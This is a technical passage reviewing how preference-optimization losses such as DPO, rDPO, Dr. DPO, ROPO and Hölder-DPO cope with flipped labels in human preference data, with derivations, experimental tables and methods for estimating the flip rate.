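Nearly half of such groups will have fewer than 20 flips. In those groups, the surplus of correct labels pushes rDPO's corrected estimate of the preference probability above 1. In practice, training for a limited number of steps keeps the margins finite, so the result depends on when training stops.

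Part of the trouble comes from the logistic loss. Chowdhury and colleagues extend their correction to SLiC, IPO, reward models and rankings of more than two answers. For IPO, whose loss is (z − 1/2)², the corrected version is bounded below, with its minimum at z = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)). Expanding it gives the original IPO loss with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε, apart from a constant and an overall scale. A developer who assumes 20% flips could therefore get the same effect by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.06, without a new loss.

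### What the guarantee covers

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the parameters learned by rDPO can be from the optimal ones. For a log-linear policy with d parameters and n pairs, the error is at most of order

(1 / (γβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n),

provided that the data vary in every feature direction. Chowdhury and colleagues then convert this into a bound on lost reward, which requires that the reference policy's own answers cover the features well.

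The correction removes the bias caused by the flips, but it can't recover the information they destroyed. Because of the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same error as DPO on clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. Im and Li's result for uncorrected DPO has the same dependence on ε.

The theorem avoids the problem of a loss with no lower limit by assuming that the parameters and the policy's outputs stay within fixed limits. Its error bound depends on those limits through 1/γ, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed margins. If margins can reach 4, 1/γ is about 57, and if they can reach 10, it is about 22,000. The bound is therefore informative only when margins stay small. For neural policies, it also contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, as Chowdhury and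 colleagues acknowledge.

### From GPT-2 to later tests

The original experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small or old even then. In the first, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and they kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs and gave each method 1,000 steps. These are the average rewards at the end:

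| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

DPO, cDPO and rDPO rank in the order that the gradient weights predict. The reported spreads around these averages are little help in judging how repeatable the result is. DPO's spread is 0.32, almost exactly what it would be if 88% of its reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0, so it reflects differences between reviews, not between training runs.

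Label smoothing did better in the two-stage pipeline. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the same kind of flipped data reached a mean reward of 0.78 without a correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss. A shrunken reward may harm reinforcement learning less than an overconfident one, though one experiment can't establish that.

The second experiment used HH-RLHF without injected flips. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. For Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 judged the model's answers against the ones people had preferred. The improvement in win rate over the starting model was 45.8% for DPO, 39.2% for cDPO and 51.2% for rDPO. On GPT-2 Large, rDPO's lead over DPO was only about two points.

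A simulation by Luo and colleagues (2026) shows more clearly what the corrections improve. They generated comparisons from a linear model with known parameters θ*, flipped 10% to 40% of the labels at random, and tuned every method on the same clean validation data. The relative error is the distance between the estimated and true parameters, divided by the length of θ*. The angle between them measures only the error in direction, which determines how a linear model ranks answers. In a separate test, they flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only clear-cut pairs with true margins of at least 3.5 in absolute value.

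| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle, random flips | Angle, clear-cut flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels known | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.078 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.150 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.147 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.093 |

With random flips, rDPO cut the relative error by more than a third but left the angle unchanged, so its only benefit was to restore the strength of the preferences. Luo and colleagues explain that, on average, flips shrink DPO's solution without turning it when they are unrelated to the features and the features are spread evenly in all directions. The remaining error in direction comes from limited data, which rDPO does not correct for.

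When the flipped pairs were clear-cut, the exact likelihood came close to the result with the true labels, while rDPO barely improved on DPO. Flipping an obvious pair produces a strong contradiction, which the likelihood discounts and rDPO amplifies.

When Luo and colleagues later tested the losses on a language model and supplied the injected flip rate, rDPO recovered part of the win rate that DPO lost, but cDPO recovered none. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) names rDPO and cites Chowdhury and colleagues for it, but prints the cDPO formula, which has a plus sign where rDPO has a minus, so the name alone is not enough to tell which loss a study ran.

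The same mix-up is easy to make in software. The *TRL documentation*, which covers Hugging Face's widely used training library, gives both methods the same setting for the assumed flip rate, "label_smoothing". Users who want rDPO must also select the "robust" loss, or they will get cDPO. PyTorch's torchtune library uses the same setting name for cDPO in its loss code.

### Misjudging the flip rate

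Developers seldom know ε, so the cost of a wrong guess matters as much as performance at the right one. Suppose a share s of the recorded labels in a large group of similar pairs favors answer A. Both rDPO and the exact likelihood then settle where the policy assigns A the probability

(s − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

if that number lies between 0 and 1. Take the earlier example, in which 90% of careful labelers prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, so that A wins 74% of the time:

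| Assumed flip rate | cDPO's probability for A | rDPO or exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 74% | 74% |
| 10% | 69% | 80% |
| 20% (correct) | 64% | 90% |
| 25% | 62% | 98% |
| 30% | 60% | 100%, no finite margin |

Underestimating the flip rate by ten percentage points still recovers some of the preference strength that the flips removed, but overestimating it by the same amount turns a 90% preference into certainty. Where all careful labelers agree, any overestimate has this effect. The exact likelihood handles this better than rDPO because its gradient shrinks as the model approaches certainty, while rDPO's stays constant.

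Copas had noticed a related tendency in fitting procedures designed to resist outliers. He reported that they give larger coefficients than ordinary maximum likelihood, and argued that the coefficients need a correction that shrinks them. In Luo and colleagues' simulation without flips, DPO had a relative error of 0.162. The error was higher for the methods that assumed a positive flip rate, at 0.311 for the exact likelihood and 0.445 for rDPO.

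A developer who is unsure of the flip rate should therefore guess low. On HH-RLHF, an assumed rate of 10% worked best for Chowdhury and colleagues, well below the 25% estimated from reward models. Their result doesn't contradict that estimate, because held-out accuracy depends on rankings, which symmetric flips leave largely unchanged.

Experiments that supply "the true flip rate" usually supply only the rate of injected flips. If the original labels already contained errors, correcting the loss with this rate removes, on average, only the effect of the injected flips. The best possible result is then what DPO would have learned from the original, flawed labels.

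### When flips are not symmetric

Some asymmetry in labelers' error rates is harmless. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider labelers who err at one rate when the first answer is better and at another when the second is. Swapping the two answers also swaps the label, so the loss doesn't depend on the order in which a dataset lists them. They conclude that such noise is equivalent to symmetric noise at the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each answer is better. If the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and labelers make no mistakes on those but mislabel half of the rest, the equivalent flip rate is 10%.

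Correcting the loss with a single flip rate ε works only if pairs with different flip rates otherwise look alike. Nishimori and colleagues motivate their model with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3's, regardless of quality. This annotator's flip rate is zero when GPT-4's answer is better and 100% when it is worse. A policy can often recognize the two models' styles, so shuffling the order of the answers doesn't spread the errors evenly, and no single ε describes them.

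Applying a single flip rate to every pair can make a bias worse. In the earlier example of labelers who favor length, 7% of all labels were wrong, but all the errors fell on the 10% of pairs where the shorter answer was better. Plain DPO settles at a margin of −0.85 for these pairs. With ε set to the correct average of 7%, rDPO and the exact likelihood settle at −1.01, a stronger preference for the worse answer. The other 90% of pairs contain no flips, so 7% is an overestimate there and the margin has no limit. Both corrections strengthen whichever preference most of the recorded labels support. On the 10% of pairs with errors, cDPO does the least harm, with a margin of −0.72, because it weakens every preference.

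Luo and colleagues' simulation shows the milder form of this failure. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, rDPO reduced the relative error from 0.666 to 0.556 but left the angle almost unchanged, at 0.592 compared with 0.591 for DPO. Using the exact likelihood gave an angle of 0.571, still far from the 0.153 achieved with the true labels.

The natural fix is to give each pair its own flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* does this with a logistic regression that predicts the flip probability from features of the pair. In the exact likelihood, a pair with a predicted rate above one half gets a negative weight, so the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label, which is the right correction for the length-biased pairs. The paper proves that with enough data and a correct flip model, the corrected loss leads to the same policy as clean labels would. However,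 its proof that the flip model converges starts from a policy or reward model that already reflects the clean preferences.

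## Do losses that discount strong disagreement work better?

Of the three corrections that use a known flip rate ε, only the exact likelihood gives a strongly misranked pair less weight than an undecided one. Several other losses do this without an estimate of ε. The theory behind them comes from classification, where *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) and *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) studied losses for which random label errors change only the scale of the expected loss, up to an added constant.

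### A condition that removes the flip rate

Let ℓ(z) be the loss on a pair with recorded margin z, and suppose that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K at every margin. If labels flip with probability ε, the expected loss on a pair is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

Symmetric flips at rate ε multiply the expected clean loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant. As long as ε is below one half, neither change affects which policy has the lowest expected loss, so the developer doesn't need to know ε. The expected gradient shrinks but keeps its direction, so with unlimited data the flips slow training without changing the policy it reaches.

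DPO's logistic loss fails the condition that L(z) + L(−z) be constant, since the sum is 1.39 at z = 0 and 4.04 at z = 4. The sigmoid loss, σ(−z), meets it because σ(−z) + σ(z) = 1. The sigmoid loss is also redescending, meaning that its gradient weight falls toward zero as the margin becomes strongly negative. The weight is σ(z)σ(−z), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.10 at ±2 and 0.02 at ±4.

Differentiating the condition shows that any such loss has the same weight at z and −z. A flipped label therefore gets the same weight as the correct label would have on the same pair. If 10% of labels are flipped, those labels have 10% of the total weight at every margin, whereas under DPO their share reaches 45% at a margin of 2.

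The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, also meets the condition, but the only convex losses that do are straight lines like this one. If ℓ is convex, K − ℓ(−z) is concave, and the two can be equal only if ℓ is a straight line. Since the unhinged loss can fail even on clean data, a more useful loss of this kind has to be non-convex. The sigmoid loss solves Long and Servedio's four-example problem in principle, because with symmetric flips it approaches its lowest expected value only when the classifier gets all four examples right.

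### Correct rankings, exaggerated strengths

Nishimori and colleagues apply the condition to reward models and to a version of DPO that they call SymPO. They also prove that if a learned reward ranks all answers in the same order as the true reward, the policy that maximizes the learned reward minus the usual penalty earns more true reward on average than the reference policy. They assume that the data cover every possible pair and that the reward model can represent any function.

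The theorem gives only limited support for symmetric losses, because it guarantees some improvement over the reference, however small, and doesn't compare SymPO with DPO. Under the same assumptions, DPO also learns the correct ranking from symmetrically flipped labels, so the practical advantage of a symmetric loss has to come from limited data or limited models.

The sigmoid loss also exaggerates preferences. In a large group of similar pairs, the correct labels outweigh the flips at every margin, so there is no balance margin and the policy's preference keeps growing. Liang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy assigns answer A a probability of 1 if more than half of careful labelers prefer it and 0 if fewer than half do, so the optimum is the same for a 51% majority as for a 99% majority.

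Zhang and Sabuncu's *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) offers a compromise from classification. For two classes, their loss is

(1 − σ(z)^q) / q,

with q between 0 and 1. It approaches the logistic loss as q approaches 0 and equals the sigmoid loss at q = 1. The gradient weight is σ(z)^q σ(−z), and setting the opposing pushes equal shows that the balance margin is 1/(1 − q) times DPO's.

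In the earlier example, 90% of careful labelers prefer A, but 20% of labels are flipped, so DPO settles at a probability of 74% for A. With q = 0.5 the policy settles at 89%, close to the correct 90%, and with q = 0.7 it settles at 97%. The close match at q = 0.5 is a coincidence, because the same setting would turn the 90% preference into 99% if no labels were flipped.

### Dr. DPO trains on the best case

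*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* introduced Dr. DPO, short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO". Its loss is

−β′ log mean[σ(z)^(1/β′)],

where the mean runs over the pairs in a batch and β′ is a new constant, separate from β. Each pair's weight is σ(z)^(1/β′) σ(−z), divided by the batch mean of σ(z)^(1/β′). Apart from that shared divisor, this is the generalized cross-entropy weight with q = 1/β′. At the default, β′ = 1, the weight has the shape σ(z)σ(−z), and over a whole dataset the loss has the same minimizer as the sigmoid loss. As β′ grows, Dr. DPO approaches ordinary DPO.

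The paper presents Dr. DPO as protection against the worst case, so its low weight on high-loss pairs is puzzling. Distributionally robust optimization normally trains on whichever reweighting of the data, within a fixed distance of the original, has the highest loss, and this raises the weight of high-loss pairs. Dr. DPO instead uses the reweighting with the highest log-likelihood, which is the best case for the current policy.

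In the paper's toy example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and the second label is flipped. With β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO puts nearly all the weight on the first pair, and the total log-likelihood rises from −1.1 to −0.2. The paper calls this a worst-case distribution, although it raises the likelihood. A true worst-case version with β′ = 1 would give each pair a weight proportional to e^(−z), which is 7.4 at a margin z of −2 and 55 at −4, so it would amplify flips far more than DPO does.

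Discounting strong disagreement is reasonable if most labels are right and the policy has learned from them. In the original experiments, which trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, Dr. DPO's held-out accuracy was 66.2% without injected flips, compared with 63.6% for DPO. With 40% of training labels flipped, Dr. DPO scored 58.8% and DPO scored 55.2%. The test labels also contain errors, which shrink the measured difference. If a random quarter of the test labels are wrong, the scores at 40% flips correspond to true accuracies of about 68% for Dr. DPO and 60% for DPO.

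The win rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. When 40% of labels were flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, but Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Random flips add no information about what people prefer, so some of Dr. DPO's 12.7-point lead probably reflects chance or details of training.

### ROPO mixes two losses and filters the data

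Liang and colleagues keep a small part of the DPO loss. Their method, ROPO, uses

[4α / (1 + α)²] · [L(z) + ασ(−z)],

where L is the DPO loss and the factor in front scales the largest gradient weight to 1. The weight is [4α / (1 + α)²] · σ(−z) · (1 + ασ(z)). With their usual setting, α = 14, the sigmoid loss counts 14 times as much as the DPO loss. The weight peaks near a margin of zero and falls as the contradiction grows, but it levels off at about a quarter of its maximum instead of reaching zero.

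ROPO's DPO term is meant to soften preferences, which Liang and colleagues think could help avoid discrimination against minorities. The term restores a finite balance margin, but the margin is high, at 4.8 with 10% flips compared with 2.2 for DPO. In the example with a 90% preference and 20% flips, ROPO settles at 97%.

ROPO also alternates between training and a filtering step that drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped pair, the current model writes three new answers, and ROPO forms candidate pairs in which one of the original answers is preferred to a new one. It then adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

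On Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B, flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth with the highest loss under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so they would rank any given model's pairs in the same order. The improvement must therefore come from training, which left the ROPO model fitting the wrong labels less closely.

Flipping 40% of the labels cost ROPO at most 3.4 points of win rate across two models and three datasets, while DPO lost between 4.0 and 21.6 points. The ablation for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback separates the parts:

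| Method | None injected | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Loss, filtering and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

In these figures, the loss added 3.7 points at 40% flips and filtering added another 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method. Without injected flips, the loss alone did slightly worse than DPO, but that DPO score comes from a separately trained model.

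ROPO's largest leads are on Reddit summaries, where it beats DPO by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama even without injected flips. The new pairs may explain part of this, because they train the model to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own, and GPT-4 then judged the model's summaries against summaries from the same dataset.

### Hölder-DPO and the redescending guarantee

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, make the redescending property a formal requirement. They use the influence function, which measures how far the optimal parameters move when a very small share of flipped labels is added to clean data. They call a loss redescending if this influence falls to zero as the model's disagreement with the flipped label grows without limit. With DPO, the influence levels off at a positive value. The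 limit is higher for rDPO and lower for cDPO, though still not zero.

Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, replaces the usual measure of mismatch between model and data with one that statisticians designed to resist outliers. In the form that they train with, the loss on a pair is

γσ(z)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ)σ(z)^γ,

where γ controls how strongly it discounts contradiction. Differentiating gives a weight proportional to σ(z)^γ σ(−z)². Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the influence of a flip vanishes in the limit, provided that the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities stay bounded and change smoothly.

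They also state that no earlier preference loss has this property, and they list Dr. DPO among the losses that lack it. Dr. DPO's formula contradicts this, because the factor σ(z)^(1/β′) falls to zero as the margin becomes very negative, while the batch mean in the divisor does not. The exact likelihood is also redescending.

At the default γ = 2, Hölder-DPO's loss is 2σ(z)³ − 3σ(z)². Its values at z and −z always add up to −1, so it meets the symmetry condition. It doesn't require the flip rate to find the right ranking, and it has the same all-or-nothing optimum as the sigmoid loss. At γ = 1, the loss equals (1 − σ(z))² apart from a constant, and its optimum is at DPO's balance margin.

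Fujisawa and colleagues tested several values of γ, and their results fit this analysis. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of movie reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. The mean reward was 0.90 at γ = 1, 0.94 at γ = 2 and 0.96 at γ = 6, the best value they tried.

The following table compares the shapes of the curves, with each weight divided by the same loss's weight at margin zero to remove differences in scale.

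| Recorded margin | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | ROPO, α = 14 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

An influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination, so the theorem alone doesn't cover a dataset with 40% flips. For that case, Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that the average of σ(z)^γ over the flipped pairs is close to zero once the model has learned the true preferences. With γ = 2, a flip on a pair with a true margin of 4 contributes 0.0003 to that average, but a flip on a pair with a true margin of 0.5 contributes 0.14. The assumption therefore fits blatant errors better than mistakes on close pairs, which labelers are more likely to make. Mistakes on close pairs also do less harm, so the poorer fit matters less.

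### Weights from tokens and from a stress test

Dr. DPO gives each pair a single weight, as does a later method called wDPO. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is too coarse, since a rejected answer can contain correct steps and a preferred one can contain errors. Their method, PORT, gives every token position t its own weight inside the margin:

w_t = γ · exp(−ρ(F_l,t − F_w,t)).

F is the token's percentile rank, by probability, among all tokens in the batch. A position has less influence when the model assigns a much higher probability to the loser's token than to the winner's. The method needs no extra model or gradient computation.

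PORT's results could reflect better scaling as well as the suppression of bad tokens. The experiments use ρ = 0.3 and γ = 1.5, which limits the weights to between 1.1 and 2.0. Every position therefore counts for more than it does under DPO, and the largest possible weight is less than twice the smallest, so PORT acts partly like a larger β. PORT also compares tokens at the same position in two answers, and after the first few words those tokens may be largely unrelated.

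*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces GAPO, which weights each pair by how far its margin drops under a small change to the model's parameters, rather than by the margin itself. GAPO measures margins using the average log-probability per token, without a reference policy. For each batch, it temporarily moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest. It then records the drop Γ in each pair's margin and gives the pair the weight βσ(m − βΓ), where m is a fixed target. Pairs whose margins drop further therefore have less influence on training.

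The signal identifies flips only weakly. At the end of the first epoch in a run with 20% flips, flipped pairs made up 30% of the lowest-weighted fifth and 17% of the highest-weighted fifth, so most of the pairs that GAPO discounts most are correct. The stress test also roughly doubles the time per training step relative to SimPO, which uses the same margins without the test.

### Comparisons across studies

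Several groups have tested both Dr. DPO and rDPO with random flips. All used a GPT model as the judge, but their comparison answers and training settings differed, so win rates can be compared only within a row.

| Source | Model and data | Flips | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | 40% | 49.0% | 53.5% | 61.7% | – |
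| Fujisawa and colleagues | Ministral-8B, OASST1 | 40% | 58.0% | 57.4% | 60.6% | Hölder-DPO, 63.1% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | NeMo-12B, OASST1 | 40% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 62.0% | Hölder-DPO, 64.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, AlpacaFarm | 30% | 56.8% | 62.1% | 61.6% | PORT, 67.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AlpacaFarm | 30% | 46.3% | 50.4% | 52.5% | PORT, 53.6% |

Dr. DPO beats DPO in every row, including the four from other researchers, which is good evidence that discounting strong disagreement helps when the flips are random. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Dr. DPO leads DPO by almost 13 points in its own paper but by 2 to 6 points in the other rows. Its lead over rDPO is 8 points in its own paper and between −0.5 and 3 points elsewhere.

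Each new method also does better than Dr. DPO in the study that introduces it, which is common when researchers know their own method best. In a test with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, GAPO scored higher than SimPO with noisy labels, but it already did so without them. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced GAPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.7% to 27.8% and SimPO's from 32.1% to 25.1%, a slightly smaller drop.

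### When flips depend on length

Random flips are the easiest case for these methods, because the correct labels agree with one another and the wrong ones don't. Cho, Kim and Kim also tried flips that follow a pattern. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF after selectively reversing labels so that shorter answers won more often, and measured held-out accuracy:

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
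|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

With 10% of comparisons flipped, Dr. DPO is far more accurate than DPO. From 20%, it is less accurate than DPO and falls below the 50% expected from guessing. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the longer answer truly wins half of the pairs and all the flips fall on that half. The shorter answer is then labeled the winner in 70% of pairs at a 20% flip rate, and in 90% at a 40% flip rate. "Shorter is better" becomes the easiest pattern to learn. Once the policy has learned it, Dr. DPO discounts the remaining correct labels that favor longer answers because they look like errors.

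The earlier example of labelers who favor length leads to the same conclusion. On pairs where 70% of labels are wrong, DPO settles at a margin of −0.85. Generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.5 doubles that to −1.7, and with the sigmoid loss the margin becomes more negative without limit. Both losses reduce the extra weight that DPO gives to misranked pairs, which helps limit how negative the margin becomes.

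GAPO degrades more gradually, though it only ties with DPO when 40% of comparisons are flipped. Its lead at lower rates may come partly from averaging log-probability over tokens when it computes margins, which makes an answer's length matter less. The test doesn't include SimPO, which also averages, for comparison. DPO's accuracy rises from 51.7% to 54.3% as flips increase from 10% to 20%, so differences of a few points may be noise. Dr. DPO's decline is too large to be noise of that size, but it comes from a single study.

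### The price of ignoring contradictions

A redescending loss preserves the policy's errors as well as its correct judgments. Suppose a recorded margin changes at a rate proportional to its weight, and the sigmoid loss is scaled to match DPO's weight at a margin of zero. Raising a recorded margin from −4 to 0 then takes 5 units of time under DPO and 31 under the sigmoid loss. This delay prevents memorization when the label is flipped, but when the label is correct, the policy keeps its error six times as long. As with other uses of misranked pairs, the loss helps only where the policy judges more accurately than the labelers.

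Stronger discounting can make the error permanent. With β′ = 0.5, Dr. DPO gives less weight to a label that contradicts the policy than to one that matches it by the same margin. In a group of similar pairs with 10% flips, if the policy's margin for the true ranking falls below −2.2, the flips outweigh the correct labels and training pushes the policy further in the wrong direction. For Hölder-DPO at γ = 6, the setting with the best reward in the movie-review test, the threshold is −0.55 at 10% flips and only −0.10 at 40%.

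Because these losses are non-convex, the result depends on where training starts and what the policy learns first. Preference training starts from a favorable point because every margin is zero. But pairs share features, so early updates on one kind of pair can push another kind past the threshold where the loss begins to discount them.

PORT's theory also suggests that reweighting can begin too early. Zhu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for their reweighting to reduce the gradient bias that flips cause. Under symmetric noise, the flip rate ε must exceed the average DPO weight on correctly labeled pairs. That weight is one half at the start of training, so the condition initially fails for any flip rate below 50%. The researchers point out that discounting a pair at that stage removes more correct signal than noise. For pairs with equal margins, the condition holds only beyond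 DPO's balance margin, when flips already carry more than half of the total weight.

These losses don't need ε in their formulas, but their best settings still depend on it. In tests of Dr. DPO, the best β′ fell as the flip rate rose, and Fujisawa and colleagues write that γ works best when matched to the true rate, which is usually unknown. ROPO requires choosing α and the share of pairs to drop, and the best α also depends on the task. Smaller values worked better for dialogue and larger ones for summaries. Developers usually choose such settings on held-out comparisons. If those comparisons share the labelers' bias, tuning will favor the settings under which the model learns that bias best.

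## Can the flip rate and the flipped pairs be inferred from the data?

The corrected losses need the flip rate ε, and the redescending losses work best when tuned to it. Estimating ε is hard because a label can go against the better answer without anyone making a mistake. Let d be the true reward of answer A minus that of answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, careful labelers choose A with probability σ(d), so with symmetric flips the recorded label names A with probability

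ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d).

The labels provide information only about this combined probability. In the earlier example, several combinations of flips and real disagreement could produce the same 74% majority for A, and no number of additional labels of the same kind would determine which one is right.

### Separating flips from chance

Very clear pairs help, because careful labelers almost never choose the worse answer when d is large. Any contradictions that remain are flips. The table compares two explanations that fit equally well on the closest pairs:

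| Pairs | A's share of labels with 10% flips and d = 2, 4, 6 | A's share with no flips and d = 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | 80% | 80% |
| Clearer | 89% | 94% |
| Clearest | 90% | 99% |

With flips, the share levels off at 1 − ε. To use this pattern, a researcher must know which pairs are clearer and by how much, so the method needs a restricted model of the rewards, such as a linear function of a few features. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits a curve of this kind and notes that it can identify the flip rate only below one half. This is because replacing ε with 1 − ε and reversing every preference gives the same probabilities.

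Repeated labels are another source of information. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) proves that three independent labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates when these can differ between classes. With two classes, the three unknowns are the share of examples that are truly positive and the two error rates. Two labels per example provide only two independent frequencies, and a third label adds a third. If both classes have the same error rate ε, two labels are enough, because they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε).

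The theorem treats all the labels on an example as noisy copies of one true label, which may not be how preferences work. Under Bradley-Terry, each careful labeler makes a separate random choice, so even a hundred people's labels on the same pair would only give an estimate of the combined effect of real disagreement and flips. Their disagreements give the flip rate ε only if careful labelers would all choose the same answer.

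The most direct way to estimate the flip rate is to include comparisons with known answers, often called golden questions. If the true rate is 20%, 400 such comparisons estimate it with a standard error of two percentage points. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of a careless annotator, in one of which the annotator is either fully committed or labels at random. Random labels are wrong half the time, so if they make up a fifth of the data, the flip rate ε is 10%.

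In the other model, low commitment shrinks every reward difference. An annotator who behaves as if each difference were half its true size picks the worse answer in 5% of pairs with d = 6. When d = 1, this annotator picks the worse answer in 38% of pairs, compared with 27% for a careful labeler. Easy golden questions would therefore reveal little of this annotator's carelessness.

### The limit for a single label

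Knowing the flip rate doesn't tell a developer which labels are flipped. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can do this with one label per pair. They assume that the true preferences are already known and that a label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best test then errs with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The best test flags a label as flipped whenever the label favors the lower-reward answer. The test is wrong when a careful labeler would have chosen that answer by chance, which happens with probability σ(−|d|), the same quantity as above. The last column below gives the probability that a label favoring the lower-reward answer is flipped when only 10% of all labels are flipped.

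| True reward difference, \|d\| | Error of the best test, even odds | Contradicting labels that are flipped, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% |

When 10% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts the sign of d has more than a 50% chance of being a flip only if |d| is above 2.2, which is DPO's balance margin at that rate. For pairs with a smaller |d|, flagging no labels is the most accurate rule.

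Errors also add up over a dataset. With 10,000 pairs at |d| = 3, the test misclassifies about 470 labels under even odds. Reducing the expected number to about one requires |d| = 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. Luo and colleagues prove that, for n pairs, exact recovery succeeds with probability approaching 1 if every |d| exceeds log n by a fixed proportion. If |d| stays below some constant for a fixed share of the pairs, the chance of exact recovery approaches zero for every method. Collecting more comparisons doesn't increase the difference between the answers in each pair, so no method can find every flip in an ordinary preference dataset from single labels. A method can still estimate the overall flip rate, because errors on individual pairs can average out.

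Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, caught 95% of flips in a simulation where all flips were on clear-cut pairs, but only 30–31% of random flips when they trained a language model. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of the correct labels in the simulation and 11–13% in the language model test.

### Anchor points and similar examples

Research on classification usually describes label noise with a transition matrix, which gives the probability that an example of one true class receives the label of another. For comparisons, the order of the two answers is arbitrary, so under symmetric noise the matrix reduces to the flip rate ε.

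An anchor point is an example that certainly belongs to one class. Patrini and colleagues trained a network on the noisy labels, found the example it assigned most confidently to each class, and used the predicted probabilities for that example as a row of the noise transition matrix. For comparisons, the equivalent of anchor points is the pairs with the largest margins. If a well-calibrated model gives the winner an 88% chance on these pairs, the estimated flip rate is 12%.

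The estimated flip rate is too high if careful labelers disagree even on the clearest pairs. If 95% of careful labelers prefer the same response and 10% of labels are flipped, that response gets 86% of the labels, which implies a flip rate of 14%. An overconfident network makes the estimate too low. A model that has memorized its training labels might give the preferred responses in these pairs a 99% chance of winning, which would imply a flip rate of only 1%.

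*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) avoids anchor points by measuring how often an example's label agrees with the labels of its two nearest neighbors. Liu and colleagues explain that the neighbors' labels stand in for the missing repeated labels, so each example has three labels in total. The method assumes that all three examples have the same true label. In the 2021 paper's tests, this held for more than 99% of examples when the network that measured similarity was trained on clean labels, but for only around 80% when it was trained on noisy ones.

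Similar comparisons can have opposite true winners, for example if one prompt asks for a short answer and the other for a detailed one. An estimate of the flip rate ε based on how often neighbors' labels disagree counts these differences as flips, so it can be too high. Suppose 10% of labels are flipped and a comparison shares its true winner with a neighbor 80% of the time. Their labels then disagree in 31% of cases, and solving 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.31 gives a flip rate of 19%, almost twice the true one.

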